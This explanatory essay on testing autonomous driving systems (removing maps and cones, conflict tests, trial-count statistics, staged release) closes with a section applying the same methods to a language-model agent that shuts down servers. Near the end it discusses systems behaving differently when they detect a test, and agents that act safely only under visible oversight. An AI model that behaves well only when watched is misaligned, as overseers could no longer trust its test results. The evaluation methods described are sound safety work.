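A driving system can also depend on objects in the street. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) studied a planner that receives a list of objects and their exact positions instead of camera images, which makes its input easy to edit. In one scene, roadworks blocked the car's lane, with a warning sign in front and cones behind it. When the researchers deleted the cones, the planner didn't react to the sign or avoid the obstacle. When they kept the cones but moved the roadworks into the opposite lane,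 it still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. It had learned a fixed reaction to cones. The ramp test should therefore include closures with only a sign, closures with only cones, and cones stacked beside an open ramp.

Many supports get worse without disappearing, so the team can weaken them in steps. It can take away a quarter of the cones, then half, then three-quarters, or delay the closure notice by ten minutes and then an hour. It can also start the car closer to the closure, as Gerstenecker and colleagues did with their roadworks. Their planner drove round the obstacle from a moderate distance, but from closer up it failed to plan a sharper turn and its path hit the obstacle. The planner had copied an expert that always changed lanes in much the same way, so its training data had no examples of a sharper lane change.

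The most useful result of this step is the gap between the first failures and the first warnings. If the car starts entering closed ramps when half the cones are gone, but slows down or requests help only when three-quarters are gone, it fails without warning in between. An average over all levels of damage would not show that range.

### Setting the map against the street

The conflict test needs four combinations, because the map can show the ramp as open or closed and the ramp itself can be either. With invented figures, the car might drive up the ramp this often:

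| | Ramp really open | Ramp really closed |
|---|---|---|
| Map shows it open | 100% | 8% |
| Map shows it closed | 5% | 0% |

At an open ramp, changing the map changes the entry rate by 95 percentage points, so the car nearly always stays off if the map shows a closure. Some passengers have to take a detour as a result. At a closed ramp, changing the map changes the entry rate by only 8 points, so the car mostly relies on its sensors there. This difference is desirable because it makes the car cautious whenever either the map or the sensors show a closure. But 8 entries per 100 closures would still be far too many.

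If the car drives up a closed ramp, the team needs to find out why. Cercola and colleagues separate three possible causes: the model did not detect the hazard, the planner couldn't produce a safe response, or the hazard had too little influence on the plan. They built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for an obstacle. A simple classifier could detect the obstacle from the model's internal activity almost without error. Yet in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres ahead, the model's planned path still ran into it.

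The researchers then used the obstacle's exact position to steer the planner while it generated a path, without retraining it. The share of plans that hit the obstacle fell from 58.1 to 14.5 per cent. Since the model had registered the obstacle and the planner was able to brake, the main remaining cause was that the model's information about the obstacle had too little influence on the planned path. If the same were true at the ramp, better cone detection would not help.

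A model's stated reasons are also not enough to show what its driving depends on. When Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle sideways, the share of written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 per cent, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a way to test whether a stated reason affects the model's path. Researchers erase the object given as the reason from the images, run the model again, and compare the change in its path with the change caused by blanking the cameras.

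Real examples of maps that conflict with the road are scarce. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a dataset that includes places where the map still shows an old road layout, but its test set for end-to-end driving has only five such scenes, covering 0.7 km. Most teams will have to create conflicts by staging closures on a test track or in a simulator, or by editing a correct map.

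### Moving the system to matched new places

A new place differs from the old one in many ways, so the team should pair each ramp in the training area with one outside it that has a similar curve, speed limit and closure. Hubbertz and colleagues matched scenes by road shape for this reason, and Poh and colleagues added a control model that couldn't recognise places.

Without such matching, the result is hard to interpret. The planner of Gerstenecker and colleagues scored 28.6 on routes in a town in its training data, and 13.4 on those routes when trained without that town. It received exact object positions, so unfamiliar camera images can't explain the drop. But the town had supplied nearly 40 per cent of the training data, and removing it also made the training set less varied. Leaving out a similar amount of data from other towns instead would have shown how much of the drop was due to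 reduced variety.

A company also can't assume that a result from one city will hold in another. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, tested six driving models on real images from which they had erased a pedestrian. In 787 cases, the model's plan without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of where that person walked. When the researchers restored the pedestrian, the model planned a clear movement to avoid them in only 15 of those cases (1.9 per cent). The plans covered two and a half seconds of recorded scenes, so this is not a crash rate. But the models' rankings on two leading benchmarks poorly predicted how they behaved near pedestrians at the new site.

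Yang and colleagues wrote down in advance which findings they expected to carry over between cities where traffic keeps right and cities where it keeps left. The ranking of the models by how far they planned to drive carried over, but the distances themselves and the verdict on how well the models responded to danger did not. Likewise, an entry rate measured at ramps in Phoenix may be a poor guide to the rate at ramps in San Francisco.

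### How many passes are enough?

Suppose that the car passes every one of n independent trials. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the p for which a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean passes, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. One failure in 300 passes raises it to about 1.6 per cent. Whether 1 per cent is good enough depends on how often the fleet meets closures. If the fleet meets 100 closed ramps a week, a 1 per cent failure rate means that a car enters one about once a week. To support a rate below one in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 clean passes. Five clean passes, one for each map-change scene in the dataset above, would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent.

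The bound holds only for the kind of closure tested. Suppose all 300 test closures took place in daylight with the cones in place. Suppose also that one real closure in ten is at night with some cones knocked over, and that the car enters half of those. Its true failure rate is then at least 5 per cent, although the test supported a rate below 1 per cent.

The trials must also be independent. Ten runs at one ramp are worth less than one run at each of ten ramps, because whatever helps the car the first time will probably help it again. A common correction is

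- effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of runs at each ramp and r measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. With 300 runs at 30 ramps and r = 0.5, the effective number is about 55, and the upper bound rises from 1 to about 5.5 per cent. Poh and colleagues dealt with the same problem by calculating their uncertainty over whole drives, since scenes from one drive resemble each other.

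In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock used the same arithmetic to calculate that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of American drivers. The human rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and three divided by that rate gives 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The calculation assumes that the system stays the same, but companies change their software often.

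Testing at closed ramps is much faster because every trial includes the rare condition. But it measures only how often the car enters a closed ramp, so the team still has to estimate how often the fleet encounters closures and how often entering a closed ramp would hurt someone.

Some questions need far fewer trials than others. Yang and colleagues needed 14 images to judge whether a model was unduly sensitive to lighting, and 51 to judge how far it planned to drive compared with a human. They needed hundreds to judge how well it responded to danger.

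### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the company takes supports away one at a time on real roads. The software can first run in the background while a person drives, so engineers can compare its plan with the driver's at every road closure. It then drives with a safety driver, and later without one in a few cars, on roads and at hours for which the company has evidence.

Developers should decide when to move to the next stage by how many closures the fleet has encountered. A small fleet that encounters five closed ramps a week would need more than a year to reach 300, so most of the evidence will have to come from staged closures. Developers can use the early road stages to check whether staged closures resemble real ones.

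Waymo began resuming freeway driving nine days after it started installing its June remedy, and four days before every car had the new software. That left little time to encounter many real closures, and the company's report doesn't give the number of closures it staged instead. The problem had returned by October.

Waymo reasonably argues that only fully driverless operation reveals some situations, because human supervisors may resolve them without realising it. A safety driver who changes lanes early may never find out that the car would have taken the closed ramp. Engineers can recover part of the missing evidence by simulating, for each takeover, what the car would have done without it. But the first driverless stage is still the first full test without human supervisors, which is a good reason to keep it small.

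Someone also has to notice the failures. Waymo uses software called the Critic to look for poor driving in the millions of miles its cars cover each week, so that the driving system isn't "grading its own homework". But a Critic that used the car's own map could classify driving up a closed ramp as normal. Comparing the cars' tracks with the road authority's records of closures would catch entries onto closed roads that both systems missed.

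### What these tests can miss

The most serious objection to ablation is that removing an input creates a situation that never occurred in the model's training. Performance may drop because the model needed the information or because the blank input was unfamiliar. Training a second model without the input helps to separate these two causes. Suppose a car behaves safely in 99 per cent of runs with its map and 80 per cent without it, while a car trained without a map behaves safely in 95 per cent. The missing information then accounts for about 4 points of the 19-point drop. The other 15 points are lost because the first car was not trained to drive without a map, and such training could recover much of that loss.

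For the same reason, the drops in performance from removing two different inputs may not be comparable. Monninger and colleagues blanked out their model's camera features in 30 per cent of training steps so that it would make more use of the map, but the standard version was never trained with an incomplete map. Simply removing each input in turn would therefore understate the cameras' importance relative to the map.

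A control edit can also measure the effect of novelty. To check whether the models were reacting to traces of the editing rather than to the missing pedestrian, Yang and colleagues pasted similar patches onto empty road. The plans changed by 5 to 17 per cent as much as they did when a pedestrian was removed, so the traces explained only a small part of the effect. A drop in performance caused entirely by novelty still matters for safety if the input can fail on the road, but it calls for a different repair.

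Engineers can only test the removal of supports they have listed. The best way to find others is to change many things at once, for example by taking the car to a city where the company has prepared nothing, and to look for a drop in performance that the listed supports don't explain. Engineers can then search for the cause by restoring half of the remaining differences at a time. With 16 differences and a single cause, they would find it in four rounds. If there were several causes and each could make up for the absence of another, the search would take much longer and would probably miss some.

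Many developers add a monitor that warns when an input looks unfamiliar. It typically converts each scene into a list of numbers, measures how far that list is from the lists for the training scenes, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. Such monitors can fail badly. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported that image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned a higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to their training photographs.

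The closed ramp is a particularly hard case for a monitor because the map and the cones each look normal. Only the combination is wrong, so a monitor that checks each input separately would raise no alarm. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists monitor recall, the share of dangerous cases that a monitor catches, among the evidence the field still needs. Staging conflicts between the map and the street would be a good way to measure it.

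Finally, a system may behave differently in a test because it detects signs of the test, even if it has no intention to deceive. One of Lambert and Hays's models recognised edited maps from signs of the editing alone. Language models can even state that they are being tested. A system that passes may therefore behave well in general, or only when it recognises a test. More realistic tests reduce the problem, but a team can't prove that it has removed every clue.

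### Testing a language-model agent

The same steps work for a language-model agent, with prompts, tools, permissions and signs of oversight in place of maps and cones. Suppose a company uses an agent to shut down old servers. The agent's instructions list one server as unused, but the server's logs show that customers are connected to it. The list is like the outdated map, and the agent should stop and ask.

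The team's list of supports might include an instruction to check before deleting, a tool that shows logs, a limit on which servers the agent can reach, and a person who approves each shutdown. The list should also cover what the agent was given during training. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of methods in which a language model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information, warns that this information can harm the learner. The more the information gives away the solution, the greater the risk that the learner memorises it.

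Removing supports is fairly easy in a copy of the company's network where nothing real can break. The team can delete the sentence about checking, take away the log tool or widen the agent's permissions, and count how often the agent shuts down the live server. To degrade a support, the team can make the instruction vaguer or place it a hundred steps before it matters. In the conflict test, the team compares runs with an accurate list to runs with a wrong one, keeping the logs the same.

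Testers can also run an agent with and without the logs. If it makes the same decisions either way, it isn't using them, however often it mentions them. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) makes a similar comparison between controllers that receive camera images and blind versions, to find out whether they use the camera. The wording of the prompt also strongly changed how much the controllers appeared to rely on their images. Testers should therefore give an agent many wordings of each task, and count 300 runs of one prompt as little more than one trial.

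The team can test the effect of oversight by running the same task with a person approving each action, with a log that someone reads later, and with no sign of review. If the rate of harmful shutdowns is clearly higher without review, the team should not release the agent to work unsupervised. Telling the agent that nobody is watching would suggest a test, so the team should indicate the level of oversight through ordinary workplace details, such as whether an approval tool is present.

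The company can then expand the agent's permissions in stages, from reading the logs to proposing shutdowns, then to taking reversible actions, and finally to deletion. It should repeat the conflict tests whenever the model, the instructions or the tools change. If the agent protects the live server only when a person approves its actions, the company should keep the approval step and enforce it outside the agent's control.
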